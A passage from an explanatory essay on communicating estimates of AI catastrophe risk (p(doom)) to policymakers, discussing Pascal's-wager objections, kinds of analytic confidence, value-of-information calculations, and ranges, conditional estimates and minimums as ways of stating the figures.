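Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal punishment outweighs anything they give up by believing. They warn that if extinction is bad enough, preventing it will always be everyone's top priority. The calculation also stops being useful, because someone can always imagine another way for humanity to die out and claim that its probability is at least one in ten million. They can even imagine a tiny chance that the policy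 itself causes extinction, and nobody could say whether that chance is larger or smaller than the one the policy is meant to reduce.

But ignoring every small probability would also be a mistake. As a reader on Normal Tech notes, nobody would want a critical part in a nuclear power plant to have a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking. Engineers can test such parts and compare designs, so they know spending more on a better part will reduce the risk. When someone puts the chance of doom from some imagined cause at one in ten million, there is usually no evidence to distinguish that from one in a billion, or to show that a precaution would do more good than harm.

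This worry has little force against most of the figures people give. Hubinger's "more than 10%" isn't tiny, and at 10% the cheap policy's benefits are about eighty times its cost, even counting only people already born. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection to that calculation is that so little evidence supports the 10%.

### What should come with a number

Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three things that people mean when they say they are confident in an estimate:

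- **Reliability of the available evidence:** how sound is the information behind the number?
- **Range of reasonable opinion:** how far apart are the estimates of sensible people who know the evidence?
- **Responsiveness to new information:** how much could the number change if people learned more (the opposite of resilience)?

An estimate can do well on one of these and badly on another. When a doctor gives a 10% chance that a lump is malignant, her evidence may be good and other doctors may agree, but a biopsy next week could move her estimate close to 0% or 100%.

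Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI forecasts do badly on the first two, since the evidence is thin and informed people disagree enormously. Responsiveness is harder to judge, but it matters a lot to a government that could wait. Suppose the government's p(doom) is 10%, and adopting the $300 trillion policy now has an expected gain of $100 trillion. If a year of research would show that the right figure is either 1% or 19%, with equal chances, the government could wait and adopt the policy only if the figure turned out to be 19%. It would then gain $460 trillion half the time and nothing otherwise, or $230 trillion on average. Waiting is better unless the delay adds more than $130 trillion of expected loss.

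If the same research could move the estimate only to 9% or 11%, the government would adopt the policy either way, so it would gain nothing by waiting. A listener therefore can't tell from a p(doom) of 10% alone whether to act today or pay for research first.

When Friedman and Zeckhauser presented national security professionals with decisions like these, each of the three kinds of confidence affected their judgements differently. A forecaster can briefly cover all three. She might say that her 10% is based on indirect evidence, that well-informed people give estimates from under 0.1% to over 50%, and that tests of the next generation of models could change her estimate to 4% or 25%.

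### Other ways to say it

Valentine suggests that researchers explain the whole situation, for example by saying that there are no good models and that researchers disagree about basic assumptions, but that they would say 20% if forced to give a number. This is the most honest option for someone with a single number in mind. Unfortunately, Valentine also says that people who quote the number usually leave out the explanation.

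A range shows more uncertainty in fewer words, but headline writers may shorten "0.01% to 10%" to "up to 10%". Plain words, such as "a small but serious chance", avoid false precision, but Kent's experience shows that listeners can't be expected to interpret them the same way.

Survey figures reflect more than one person's hunch. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites the AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Most respondents were academics, so he uses the survey to show that concern isn't limited to employees of AI companies. The survey is good evidence for that claim but weaker evidence that the risk is 10%, because of the problems with wording and response rates. Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers should ignore surveys that simply add up researchers'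 numbers.

A pair of conditional estimates is usually the most useful form for a policymaker. The forecaster who gave 15% if companies and governments carry on as they are, and 2.5% under strict international limits, thinks the limits would remove 12.5 percentage points of risk. By the values used above, that reduction is worth $1,000 trillion, so she should support the limits even if they cost $300 trillion. But she now has two guesses to defend instead of one, and a campaigner for limits could easily exaggerate the difference between them.

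Gold would prefer researchers to give no number. He accepts that AI poses serious risks and that people should warn the public, but thinks they can do so by explaining how things could go wrong. That works well for readers with time to follow the explanation, but a minister deciding whether to prioritize AI or pandemics will ask how large the risk is. If careful people won't answer, she will hear only from less careful people. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* warns that expert knowledge can do harm if experts are so hesitant that overstated claims displace what they know.

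A speaker who can't defend a particular number may still be able to defend a minimum. Hinton set one when he said it would be foolish to assume a risk as low as 1%. If he can give the public good reasons for that minimum, they are enough to justify the $1 trillion policy, which at a 1% risk prevents eight times as much expected loss as it costs. To justify the $300 trillion policy, he would have to show that the risk is above 7.5%, with evidence good enough to rule out 5%.
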